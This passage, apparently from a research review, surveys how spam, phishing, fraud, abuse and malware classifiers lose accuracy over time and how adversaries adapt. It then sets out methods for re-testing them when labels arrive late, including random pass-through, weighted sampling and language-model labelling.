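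This does not mean Barracuda's classifiers needed a new test every day. The detector's rule stayed the same while the counts it relied on were refreshed daily. This reduces the need for retraining, because the fast-changing information is in the inputs. But those counts came from Barracuda's other classifiers. If these all missed a new kind of phishing, its senders would look legitimate to the new detector too, so someone still has to test the whole system on mail it let through.

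### Payment fraud

Evidence on payment fraud is limited because companies keep the best data private, and the public studies either use one widely used data set or simulate the payments. Dasari notes that companies commonly retrain on a fixed schedule, partly because there is little evidence on when smarter methods work better. The public payment data that Dasari examined showed no consistent loss of performance.

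*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) uses a stricter design on what appears to be the same data. It trains a fraud classifier on the earliest 60% of transactions and tests it on four later windows of 59,054 each. It also selects features and handles missing values using only the training period, so no later data leaks into the model. The share of fraud differs between windows, which by itself shifts precision and F1. This design can measure how one frozen model declines, but finding the best update interval would require comparing several models updated at different rates.

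*Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) compares a frozen model with one retrained every month, using simulated card payments. It examines which features drove the models' scores, but does not show how much fraud each model missed over time. For each month, it ranks the features by how much they contributed to the scores, then measures how well the monthly rankings agree, with 1 meaning identical order. For fraudulent payments, agreement was 0.82 with the frozen model and 0.68 with monthly retraining. Across all payments, it was 0.97 and 0.71.

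Retraining therefore changed what the model based its decisions on more than the changing data did. That is a reason to test each retrained fraud model before release, but it doesn't show how often to retrain. The simulated fraudsters also don't react when a bank blocks them, so the study cannot show how quickly real ones would make a model less accurate. Fraud labels arrive late, which makes this decay harder to measure. For now, a bank that wants a decay curve for its fraud classifier will have to build one from its own records.

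### Abusive content

Losses are clearer for hate speech and abuse classifiers. *HALTT* (2026) reports that earlier studies consistently found sharp drops in performance on posts written long before or after the training data. The most specific figures come from a study of Italian tweets by Florio and colleagues, summarised in *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022). The study trained two classifiers on tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on a new set each month from September 2018 to February 2019. Over those six months, F1 fell by 0.227 for one and 0.284 for the other. A loss that large would make most moderation tools unusable, though the training set had only 4,000 tweets and was already more than half a year old when testing began.

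Justen and colleagues ran a larger test on 256,173 comments sent to a German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Professional moderators had read every comment before publication and rejected about 6.5%, and the data included these rejected comments. The researchers trained one classifier on the first year and another on the same number of comments from the whole period. They tested both on comments from the last eight months. The classifier trained only on the first year did worse, and its performance dropped sharply when the COVID-19 pandemic began. Most of the new words in that period related to the pandemic. This was ordinary drift, caused by readers arguing about a new subject, and nobody setting a re-test schedule in 2019 would have anticipated it.

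The definition of abuse can change too. A newspaper's managers may decide to reject milder insults, or a new law may require it, and the classifier's recall then falls immediately, even if the comments haven't changed. Operators know about these changes in advance and can plan a re-test for the day the rule takes effect.

A falling F1 does not always mean that a classifier is catching less. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, had the best overall score, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Another model never labelled any post hateful, and its scores imply that hateful posts made up about 50% of the sample in 2017 and 29% in 2022. Those shares make it possible to break down GPT-4o's results further.

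| | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of posts that were hateful | 50% | 29% |
| Recall | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| False-positive rate | 31% | 36% |
| F1 on hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Recall did not change. If the false-positive rate had also stayed at 31%, F1 would still have dropped to about 0.64 because hateful posts had become rarer. Roughly four fifths of the apparent decline therefore came from the make-up of the sample. The test also did not measure how a model ages, because GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, later than any of the posts.

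Some users misspell words or invent codes to get past moderation, such as "unalive" for "kill". Little research has measured how fast this makes a classifier less accurate. The nearest evidence is a second experiment in *Hatevolution*, which replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined word of the same meaning. GPT-4o's classification changed for 9.4% of the sentences, and six of the 20 models changed on more than 10%. But nobody coined these words, such as "doomscrolling", to fool a moderator, so deliberate codes could well have a larger effect.

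Training on deliberate attacks did not help with ordinary change either. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested four versions of one classifier, trained on successive rounds of posts that people had written to fool it. The three later versions scored slightly lower than the first on the dated Reddit posts.

### Public collections and live traffic

Filters may decay faster in use than the flattest curves here suggest, which are those for spam in 2009 and for Ethereum contracts. As with the malware archives, the opponents in these collections were never trying to beat the filter being tested, but a sender blocked by a filter in use can change the message and try again.

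Collections also contain a different mix of mail from live traffic. Bait addresses mostly attract bulk mail, and may receive few of the tailored messages that a criminal sends to one company's accounts department. Barracuda's data have the opposite bias, because they include only phishing that had already got past any earlier filters.

Many tests also use equal numbers of bad and legitimate items, which hides how many false alarms a classifier would raise in practice. De Rosa and colleagues' best detector had a precision of 94% in the random-split test, where half the contracts were phishing. They had found only 17,455 phishing contracts, or about 0.4%, in the roughly four million they started from. At that rate, the same detector's precision would be around 7%, and even a small rise in its false-positive rate would overwhelm the people who check its alerts.

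Monthly and yearly averages can hide short failures. If a filter catches 95% of phishing on most days but misses all of it on one day each month, its monthly recall still looks healthy at about 92%. That one day is enough for an attacker who can send a whole campaign in half an hour.

The table sets out the main measurements for each kind of filter.

| Filter | Time span | Measured loss | Likely cause | Strength of evidence |
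|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Up to 10 months | Misranked pairs rose from 0.015% to 0.025% in one mailbox and from 0.02% to as much as 0.2% in another (Martins da Cruz and Cormack) | New wording and topics | Fair but old; two mailboxes |
| Phishing | 2017 to 2025 for email; 3 to 8 years for links | Email recall fell from 0.99 to 0.91 (Berjawi and colleagues); link detection fell from 86% to between 56% and 66% (Fernando and Komninos) | New wording and web addresses, plus differences between collections | Moderate for missed phishing; weak for false alarms |
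| Payment fraud | Earlier and later halves of one data set | Absent or inconsistent (Dasari) | Unknown | Very thin; no good comparison of update intervals |
| Abusive content | Six months, starting well after training ended | F1 fell by 0.23 to 0.28 (Florio and colleagues) | New topics and vocabulary | Fair for ordinary language change; almost none for coded spellings |

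## How quickly opponents respond to a defence

Once a classifier starts blocking people who profit from getting past it, its recall depends partly on how quickly they find a way round it. Published estimates of this response time range from hours to weeks, but most measure something slightly different.

### The steps of a response

When a new filter starts blocking a group's phishing emails, the group first has to notice that fewer people are falling for them. It then tries variants until one gets through, and switches the whole campaign to that variant. The defender is then exposed until it notices and responds.

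How soon opponents notice a defence depends on the feedback they get. They notice a suspended account at once, but if their messages silently go to a junk folder, they may see only a week of poor results. *Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes how Facebook used this in 2011 by making messages sent from a suspected phishing account visible only from that account. A phisher who checked only that account would think the attack was working.

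The time needed to find a variant that passes depends on how many attempts it takes and what each one costs. If one variant in 100 passes, the group needs about 100 attempts on average. *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013), a study of people who sell fake Twitter accounts in bulk, found that accounts with a confirmed email address cost about $47 per thousand. If each attempt uses up one account, 100 attempts cost less than $5. Fake accounts on services that required a phone number cost up to 150 times as much as Twitter accounts, so the same search there could cost several hundred dollars.

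Some obstacles hinder opponents less than defenders hope. The sellers failed 92% of the puzzles that Twitter used to stop automated sign-ups, but still registered thousands of accounts by trying again. On Facebook, a malicious program called Koobface got many owners of infected computers to solve such puzzles by warning that the machine would otherwise shut down.

When opponents share tools, one person's working trick can reach many of them in a single software update. Several of the Twitter account sellers changed how they registered accounts at about the same time, and Thomas and colleagues suspected that the sellers used the same software or resold each other's accounts.

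How long opponents keep trying depends on what success is worth to them. Thomas and colleagues estimated that the 27 sellers they studied together earned between $127,000 and $459,000 in a year, an average of roughly $5,000 to $17,000 each. A defence that added a few thousand dollars to a seller's yearly costs might drive some sellers out of business, but it would make little difference to a gang that empties bank accounts.

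Stein and colleagues divide the contest into four phases. In the first two, the attack gets through while the defender detects it and then prepares a response. In the last two, the defence works while the attacker notices and then changes the attack. Defenders want to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two. If an attack gets through for two days and then fails for eight, it works 20% of the time. If it fails for 18 days instead, that drops to 10%, even though the defender detects it no faster. They therefore prefer features that are hard for attackers to change, such as the internet addresses an attack comes from, over the wording of messages.

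### The cheapest disguise and the filter's reply

The game that Dalvi and colleagues proposed in 2004 gives the middle of this sequence a mathematical form. Let gap(x) be the amount by which the score of spam message x exceeds the filter's threshold. Changing feature i lowers the score by gᵢ and costs the spammer wᵢ. The spammer chooses the set of changes that solves

minimise Σ wᵢ, subject to Σ gᵢ ≥ gap(x),

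and makes them only if the total cost is less than the value of getting through. In the experiments, getting through was worth 20 and an added word usually cost 1, so the spammer could afford about 20 words. The filter's owner gained 1 for each correct decision and lost 1 for each missed spam. Blocking a legitimate message cost the owner 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the experiment.

The filter replies by working backwards. For an incoming message x′, it looks for every spam message that the spammer would have turned into exactly x′, and adds up their probabilities:

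P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x that the spammer would send as x′.

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unaltered. Legitimate senders don't disguise their messages, so the calculation for legitimate messages stays the same. A message that looks innocent can now count as spam because a disguised advertisement would look the same.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the filters missed this many of the 481:

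| What the spammer does | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Adds words, at a fixed cost per word | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, at a cost per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words got every spam message past the ordinary filter. The defender's response recovered all of the loss and also removed both of the ordinary filter's false positives. A legitimate message that resembled undisguised spam became less suspicious, since a spammer would have disguised it.

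The recovery depends on two generous assumptions: the filter is built with exact knowledge of the penalty the spammer incurs for each change, and the spammer doesn't know that the filter has adapted. Dalvi and colleagues relaxed the second assumption by letting the game continue for many rounds. In each round the spammer trained an imitation of the current filter on that filter's decisions, then designed disguises to beat the imitation. In the word-adding version, the filter's results kept alternating between two levels. Words that had made a message look innocent became common in spam, so the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail and the spammer dropped them. The words then became rare in spam, and the next filter treated them as signs of legitimate mail again. A re-test should therefore include tricks that opponents have given up, because the filter may no longer catch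 them.

The model counts rounds, so it doesn't show how many days a response takes. Calculating a disguise took less than 5 milliseconds per email in two of the three versions and about half a second in the third. This suggests that a real spammer spends the time on steps the model leaves out, mainly noticing the block and learning how the filter classifies email.

### Response times on Twitter and Facebook

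Thomas and colleagues came closest to measuring opponents' behaviour before and after a defence. They bought 121,027 accounts from the 27 sellers and built a classifier that recognised each seller's habits, such as how their software made up names and how fast it filled in the sign-up form. Twitter then used the classifier to suspend an estimated 95% of the sellers' accounts, including those not yet sold.

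The researchers immediately ordered 14,067 more accounts from ten sellers, and 90% arrived already suspended. One seller complained that everybody's stock was gone. Two weeks later, the researchers bought another 6,879 accounts. Only 54% of these arrived suspended, and prices had barely changed.

This measures how quickly sellers restocked more than how quickly they evaded the classifier. Twitter had run the classifier on existing accounts but not yet on new sign-ups, so sellers could recover by registering more accounts in the old way. Beating a classifier that checked every sign-up might have taken longer. The full recovery may also have taken more than two weeks, because the typical account was 31 days old when sold and some sellers were probably still selling accounts that had already been suspended.

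The same study has some evidence on how often sellers changed their methods without a crackdown. Thomas and colleagues trained the classifier on purchases up to a given date and tested it on all of a seller's accounts. For one seller, two purchases were enough to recognise nearly all the later accounts. Several others changed their methods around October and again around January, with long stable periods in between. A quarterly test could have kept up with these changes, although it might have come just before one.

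Attackers moved faster on Facebook. Stein and colleagues graph one phishing attack in which the attackers used a small set of accounts to steal more, and the attack was growing exponentially within a couple of hours. Facebook detected it in the eighth hour and brought it down by returning stolen accounts to their owners. Stein and colleagues don't report how long the attackers took to come back, and a single attack can't establish a typical time.

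When an attack grows that fast, delaying a fix to test it carefully lets the attack reach more users. Stein and colleagues would rather have a 2% false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. That is reasonable for an emergency fix, as long as somebody tests it properly afterwards.

### How long phishing sites last

Phishing sites have produced far more data, and their measured lifetimes vary greatly depending on when measurement begins. For *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) worked with a large financial company. Many fake pages loaded the company's logo and other images from its own servers, and each load revealed a visit to a fake page. Over a year the researchers recorded 4.8 million victims, though they could see only about 39% of the known phishing hosts that imitated the company.

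In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) checked every 30 minutes whether 286,237 phishing addresses from an industry reporting service were still online. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) starts much earlier, on the day the domain was registered.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First victim's visit | Detection | 9 hours on average | Oest and colleagues |
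| Detection | Peak of browser warnings | 7 hours on average | Oest and colleagues |
| First victim's visit | Last victim's visit | 21 hours on average | Oest and colleagues |
| Report to the industry service | Site offline | Median 5.5 hours, average 54 hours | *7 Days Later* |
| Registration of a domain for phishing | Blocklisting | Median 16.3 days | *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* |
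| Registration of a domain that criminals later hijacked | Blocklisting | Median 86 days | *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* |

The last two rows include time when the domain was idle or in legitimate use, so they greatly overstate the exposure. The first three rows are more relevant to a defender. The average campaign lasted 21 hours, browser warnings peaked about 16 hours in, and 38% of visits by victims came after detection.

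The typical campaign lasted 21 hours, but some stayed online for as long as nine months, and the largest tenth of the attacks accounted for 89% of the victims. An operator who planned for the typical campaign would miss the ones that do most of the damage.

None of these figures strictly measures response time, because a phisher may abandon a site for reasons unrelated to any defence. The closest example is an Instagram-themed campaign in *7 Days Later* that changed the destination of its redirect nine times in 24 hours, or about once every 2 hours 40 minutes. Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist built into several major browsers, took 4.5 days on average to list a site and listed only 18.4% of the sites in the study. Testing a list of addresses more often won't let it keep up with a campaign that changes addresses this quickly.

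Lee, Lim and colleagues also found that sites whose appearance changed more than 100 times had a median life of 17 days, compared with less than two hours for those that changed little. They take this as evidence that changing the page helps a site survive. But it could equally be that these sites changed more because they survived longer and had more time to change.

### Testing before release

Some opponents respond to a defence before they attack. Saul and colleagues say that malware writers test early versions on public scanning services, citing *Needles in a Haystack* (Graziano, Canali and colleagues, 2015). That study examined Anubis, an online sandbox that ran submitted programs in isolation and reported what they did. Graziano later wrote that the data covered more than 30 million samples over six years and that the researchers found many cases of malware authors interacting with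 the sandbox directly during development.

Graziano and colleagues also list twelve well-known attack campaigns whose malware reached the sandbox before anyone publicly disclosed it. The gap ranged from one month for Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, to 44 months for the spying program Regin, and was more than a year for half of the campaigns. Victims or analysts could have uploaded these files instead of the malware's developers. The submissions show how long malware can exist before defenders recognise it, but the evidence for deliberate testing comes from the development cases.

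A sandbox report describes a program's behaviour, which helps an evader less directly than a list of the antivirus products that detect the program. But a malware author who can test privately against a copy of a detector needs no feedback from real attacks. The first attack already evades the detector, so the defender gets no delay after release. An operator whose detector is available to anyone, for instance in a product on sale, should assume that this is happening.

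### Whether AI tools have shortened the response

AI tools should speed up the search for a variant more than any other part of an opponent's response. A language model can write hundreds of versions of a phishing email at almost no cost. In the test mentioned earlier, rewording known phishing emails this way lowered the F1 of Gmail's filter. In Dalvi and colleagues' terms, lowering the cost of each change makes more messages worth disguising. A message that needs 30 changes at a cost of 1 each isn't worth disguising for a gain of 20, but it is if each change costs 0.5.

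AI may speed up an opponent's search for a working variant more than it speeds up the whole response. Suppose a group needs three days to notice a block, four to find a variant and three to move its campaign. If AI cuts the search to a few hours, the total falls from ten days to a little over six. To respond much faster, the group would have to automate the other steps too, and it would still depend on the feedback the defender reveals.

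Recent incident reports are consistent with this, though they concern break-ins to computer networks rather than the evasion of classifiers. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which were fast and cheap and affected organisations in several sectors (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, CyberScoop). The NCSC dated the rise to September and attributed the lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap AI models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the software gave them no new abilities.

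Officials seem to have taken some time to notice the rise. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) had reported that experts were finding many more software vulnerabilities but had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation. The two statements may cover different kinds of attack. If they cover the same kind, the increase may have begun nearly three months before the agency reported it, and a fraud or abuse team with fewer sources of information could easily take longer to notice one.

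Defenders may also find outside help harder to get. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) reports that some security firms cannot keep up with the rise in attacks, although others in the industry dispute this. A team that relies on an outside firm to investigate evasions should arrange that help in advance.

None of these reports measures the time between a block and a successful evasion, before or after AI tools became common. The phishing studies don't show whether that time has changed either, because they measured site lifetimes differently. The average was 21 hours in data from 2018 and 2019, measured between victims' visits, and 54 hours in the study published in 2025, measured from a report until the site went offline. It is reasonable to plan for faster probing, especially where attempts take little effort and the result is visible at once, but the evidence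 doesn't support cutting every re-test interval by a fixed factor.

### Starting the clock at the last change

Releasing a new model prompts opponents to adapt again. The test before release uses items they designed to beat the old model, so it can't measure how well the new one will do after they adapt to it. Running the new model alongside the old one without letting it block anything has the same limit, because opponents don't experience its decisions and so don't react to them.

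A test soon after release is also too optimistic. If Twitter had tested only on the day of the suspensions, it would have found that 90% of newly bought accounts were useless, but that figure would have been badly wrong two weeks later. The operator therefore needs to track the time since the last change of defence, as well as the time since the last test, to decide when the next test is due.

Suppose a team tests on the first day of each quarter and releases a new model on 25 March. The test on 1 April comes only a week later and finds nothing wrong. If opponents need three weeks to respond, evasion starts on 15 April and continues until the test on 1 July, 11 weeks later. An extra test one month after the release, on 25 April, would catch the evasion after 10 days.

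The right delay for this extra test depends on how fast the operator's opponents have responded before. A team can check when missed items began to rise after each past release. Without such records, it could run small tests a day, a week and a month after a release, as far as label delay allows. The same applies to a new rule or a stricter threshold if it blocks enough people for them to notice.

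Teams that retrain often can easily test their models too early. A team that retrains on the first of every month and tests on the second only measures day-old models, before most opponents have had time to respond. Running some of the tests at the end of the month would show how well each model performs after four weeks of attempts to beat it.

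## Building a test when labels are late and incomplete

A re-test needs recent items whose correct labels are known. Counting the mistakes in last month's decisions will give the wrong total, usually one that is too low, because many of those labels are missing. Some haven't arrived yet, and the correct labels for blocked items may never be known. Nobody has examined most of the items the classifier let through.

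### Late labels

A bank learns about many frauds only when the cardholder notices them. In the card-fraud system studied in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), the operator blocked 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Blocking most of the others took up to a week or ten days. A chargeback, in which the cardholder disputes a payment to get the money back, tends to come nearly a month after the payment, according to *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020). Some cardholders never notice a fraud, and others dispute a payment because the goods were poor, so even a settled label can be wrong.

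Caught frauds also get their labels sooner than missed ones. Investigators review flagged payments, though they have time for only some. As *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out, the bank learns of a missed fraud only if the customer reports it. Suppose a classifier catches 40 of a day's 50 frauds. A week later, investigators have confirmed all 40, but customers have reported only 2 of the 10 it missed. Recall on the known labels is 40 out of 42, or 95%, but true recall is 80%. The latest week will therefore tend to look better than older weeks even if true recall hasn't changed.

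Antivirus verdicts can take months to settle, and by some accounts up to a year. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) studied 1.1 million files from VirusTotal, which runs dozens of antivirus products on each file users submit. Among files scanned more than once, about 30% gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, while 0.25% lost at least five. A test that uses first-day verdicts will therefore count a lot of missed malware as legitimate files correctly passed.

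An individual antivirus product may never settle on a verdict for a file. Zhu, Shi and colleagues, in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, had 65 products rescan 14,423 files every day for over a year. Only 9% of the files had no verdict changes from any product after day 50. Products reversed more than half of all changes the next day. Requiring several products to agree gives a much steadier label than trusting any one of them. In the malware collection *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a file counted as malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and as legitimate if no product was flagging it at least 30 days after it first appeared.

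The simplest remedy is to wait for the labels. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk recorded in 2018, Manapat explained that the payment company Stripe allowed 60 days for disputes to come in, so a model that went live at the end of December was last tested on payments from October.

A team can estimate missed fraud sooner if it knows how quickly reports usually arrive. If customers have typically reported 20% of missed frauds after a week, 2 reports suggest about 10 misses. That estimate is rough with so few reports, and it fails if customers take longer to notice a new kind of fraud. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) replaced missing labels with the classifier's own probabilities, corrected using the labels that had already arrived. This recovered recall in some of their real data sets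 but only partly corrected precision and F1.

Teams that wait for labels to mature can overrate a replacement model when they compare it with the current one on old data, because the replacement may be trained on labels that weren't available at the time. Miller and colleagues retrained a malware detector every week and tested it on the following week's files. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, it caught 72% of malware when trained on the labels available at the time and 91% when trained on labels from months later. A replacement trained on the later labels could therefore look 19 points better in the test than it would be in service.

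### Letting some blocked items through

A payment that the classifier blocks never leads to a chargeback, so the bank doesn't learn whether it was fraud. Without those outcomes, the team can't calculate precision or recall.

Missing outcomes for blocked payments also distort later models. Manapat described training a fraud model exactly as the team had done a year earlier and getting much worse results. The first model had been blocking payments for a year, so their outcomes were missing from the data for the second. He said that fraudsters adapting did not explain such a large drop, but a team in this position could easily mistake the effect of missing data for adversarial drift.

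Stripe's solution was to let a small random share of flagged payments go through and see what happened. Manapat illustrated the simplest version with invented numbers, for a classifier that flags scores above 50 and lets 5% of flagged payments pass:

| | Not flagged | Flagged, let through | Flagged, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Known frauds | 10,000 | 4,000 | Unknown |
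| Each known fraud counts as | 1 | 20 | – |
| Estimated frauds | 10,000 | 80,000 | Included at left |

Each flagged payment had a 1 in 20 chance of going through, so each one that did stands for 20 flagged payments. The 4,000 frauds among those that went through represent 80,000 flagged frauds, so estimated recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 0.89. Precision is 4,000 out of 5,000, or 0.80.

The same method works when the chances vary. If item i has probability πᵢ of getting a label, it counts as 1/πᵢ items:

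estimated recall = (sum of 1/πᵢ over labelled bad items that the classifier flagged) / (sum of 1/πᵢ over all labelled bad items).

Stripe used this to make the experiment cheaper by letting through many payments that scored just above the threshold and very few with the highest scores. A payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraud, so letting it through costs more and reveals less than letting through one with a score of 51, which could easily be legitimate. Stripe can also use the same records to work out how a different threshold or a new model would have performed.

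Very small probabilities make the estimate unstable. A payment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of going through counts as 10,000 payments if it does. Stripe calculated precision and recall over a rolling 90 days, and both jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window. A minimum probability of 1% would limit any payment's weight to 100, but it would also let through more payments that are almost certainly fraud.

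Fraudsters also retry declined cards, so successive payments aren't independent. Manapat recommended making one random decision for a whole checkout session instead of a separate one for each attempt.

The losses need a limit, and Manapat gave $10,000 of deliberately accepted fraud a month as an example. It is better to set the probabilities so that the budget lasts the month, because stopping when the money runs out leaves the last days untested. A bank might also sensibly exclude very large payments, but those payments then have no chance of getting a label, and the recall estimate doesn't cover them. Prati and de Faria likewise note that an operator who checks none of the flagged items can't validate any statistical correction for them.

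Many operators can label blocked items without releasing them. A reviewer can read a blocked post or email, and an analyst can run a blocked file in isolation. Random pass-through makes most sense for payments because often only the cardholder can say whether a payment was genuine.

### How many items a test needs

Customers usually report payment fraud that a classifier misses. Missed malware and abusive posts often go unreported, so somebody has to review a random sample of what got through. The sample has to be large because bad items are rare.

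Suppose a team wants to tell a recall of 0.90 in one period from 0.80 in another, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of noticing a real drop of that size. The number of bad items it needs from each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.80)² = 196.

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If 0.5% of items are bad, finding 196 of them requires a random sample of about 39,200. Miller and colleagues assumed a budget of 80 expert reviews a day in their main simulation. At that rate, labelling the sample for one period would take 490 days.

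Testing recall against a fixed requirement takes fewer bad items than comparing two periods. To check whether recall is still 0.90, with the same risks of error, the team needs about 86 bad items. Finding them still means reviewing about 17,200 random items, which takes 215 days.

Small daily samples often contain no bad items. The chance that W random items include none is (1 − p)^W, where p is the share of bad items. With 80 labels a day and 0.5% bad items, about two days in three would produce no bad items. The formula underestimates this chance when bad items come in bursts, as in a spam campaign. Prati and de Faria simulated a stream in which about 8% of items belonged to a rare class. The formula predicted that fewer than 1% of 60-item windows would contain none of that class, but about 58% did.

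Labels collected for retraining can't simply replace the missing test labels. For instance, the monthly labels that slowed Drebin's decline were for its lowest-confidence predictions, so they were not a random sample of the apps it classified.

### Sampling more where mistakes are likely

Uneven sampling reduces the number of labels needed. Take a site with 10,000 posts a day, 50 of them abusive, and a classifier that catches 40. Suppose that 8 of the 10 it misses are among the 500 posts with scores just below the threshold. The following plan is about as precise as a random sample of 39,200:

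| Group | Posts per day | Abusive posts per day | Labels needed for one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 40 | 800 |
| Just below the threshold | 500 | 8 | 4,300 |
| All others | 9,400 | 2 | 9,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 50 | 14,600 |

The calculation assumes that when recall is 0.90, each of the two unflagged groups has half as many misses. At 80 labels a day, labeling takes about 183 days instead of 490. If 9 of the 10 misses were just below the threshold, around 10,000 labels would be enough. Most of the labels still go to the group with the fewest abusive posts, because each miss found there represents many others.

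Experience at Pinterest supports a saving of this size. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has sampled the site's content daily for over a year. An item's probability of being picked rises with its views and its risk score, and the system then weights each picked item by one over that probability. This way of picking items put 6 to 11 times as many bad items in the sample as sampling by views alone.

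Getting ten times as many bad items in the sample does not cut the labels needed to a tenth, because the extra items each carry less weight. In a simulation with 0.5% bad items, sampling by risk score made the margin of error 46% narrower, about the same gain as labeling 3.4 times as many items. Relying on the score much more heavily made the margin 2.9 times wider than moderate use did. These figures are for estimates of the share of views that went to bad content. Estimates of recall may improve less, since many of the extra bad items will be ones the classifier already catches.

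Another approach changes the sampling plan as labels arrive. The method in *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) starts from a guess about where the bad items are, then directs later labeling to the items that will most improve the estimate.

Every version of score-based sampling can miss well-disguised bad items, because a very good disguise gives an item a very low score and puts it in the group the team samples least. To guard against this, the team can give every item a reasonable minimum chance of being sampled and also sample by a signal the classifier doesn't use, such as user complaints or account age.

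### Labels from language models

Language models have made large samples much cheaper to label. In the examples Dobi and colleagues give, Pinterest's system uses one to label 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy. At 50,000 a day, labeling a random sample of 39,200 would take less than a day. The accuracy of the labels then becomes the main problem.

Even rare labelling mistakes matter when bad items are rare. Suppose a day's 10,000 posts include 50 abusive ones and the classifier catches 40, so its true recall is 80%. The language model labels all 50 correctly but also marks 0.1% of legitimate posts as abusive. That adds about 10 posts that the classifier appears to have missed, and measured recall falls to 40 out of 60, or 67%. An operator could order an expensive retraining because of these labelling errors.

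People could correct this by checking every post that the language model calls abusive. In a sample of 39,200, that means about 235 posts, or three days' work at 80 a day. These checks would not find abusive posts that both the language model and the classifier miss, so people also need to check a random sample of the posts that both accept. Pinterest sends a random subsample of its daily items to human reviewers and has experts examine the most influential cases when the measured level jumps.

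### Why a recent sample tests old attacks

Mature labels describe the period they come from, and opponents may have changed their methods since. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past evidence alone, however much there is, cannot put a limit on today's errors. Two worlds could have identical records up to now, yet every payment the classifier approves today could be legitimate in one and fraudulent in the other. Because today's labels haven't arrived, the team would see the same evidence in both worlds and make the same decision.

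The team therefore has to assume something about how fast things can change. Deng adds an allowance for the age of the labels:

upper estimate of the past error rate + (largest assumed rise per day × average age of the labels in days) ≤ acceptable error rate.

One example uses a public set of online payments with simulated random checks. Among 6,643 checked payments that the classifier would have approved, 85 were fraudulent, or 1.3%. The upper estimate, which allows for chance, was 1.906%, just under the limit of 2%. The labels were 15 days old on average, so if the fraud rate had risen by about 0.006 percentage points a day since then, the upper estimate would have reached the limit. Deng's calculation assumed no rise. The actual rate on the day of the test was 1.48%, but nobody could have known this at the time.

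Label delays quickly weaken the evidence. With hourly card data and checks on 10% of payments, the evidence supported automatic decisions 25% of the time when labels arrived immediately and 3% of the time when they took seven hours. These figures include no allowance for change, so the drop came entirely from having fewer labels.

Randomly checking more payments reduces total reviews only up to a point. In the online payment data, with a three-day delay, analysts reviewed 27% of payments when random checks covered 5%, because the team often had too little evidence to automate. Total reviews fell to 23% when checks covered 10%, but rose to 38% when they covered 30%, because the checks then made up most of the reviews.

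### Purpose-made attack tests

Testers can also make or collect attacks to use as a test set. They already know the correct label for each item, so the team can run the test on the day it releases a model, without waiting for labels. The test shows whether particular tricks work, but it can't be used to estimate recall in live traffic because nobody knows how often opponents use each trick.

One way to build such a test is to collect items that got past earlier defences. *EMBER2024* includes a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that a detector released with the collection caught 94.48% of malware in the ordinary test, at a false-positive rate of 1%, but did substantially worse on the challenge set. With 80 reviews a day, Miller and colleagues' detector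 caught 89% of all malware, but only 42% of the malicious files that every antivirus product had missed at first.

Another way to build a test is to disguise known attacks. Zhu and colleagues put existing ransomware, which locks a victim's files for money, through two commercial tools that scramble a program's code. They then ran each of the 120 new files to confirm that it still did its damage, since missing a file that no longer works does no harm. They also scrambled harmless programs with the same tools and found that some antivirus products were prone to false alarms on them. Without that comparison, a product that flags everything scrambled would seem excellent at detecting ransomware.

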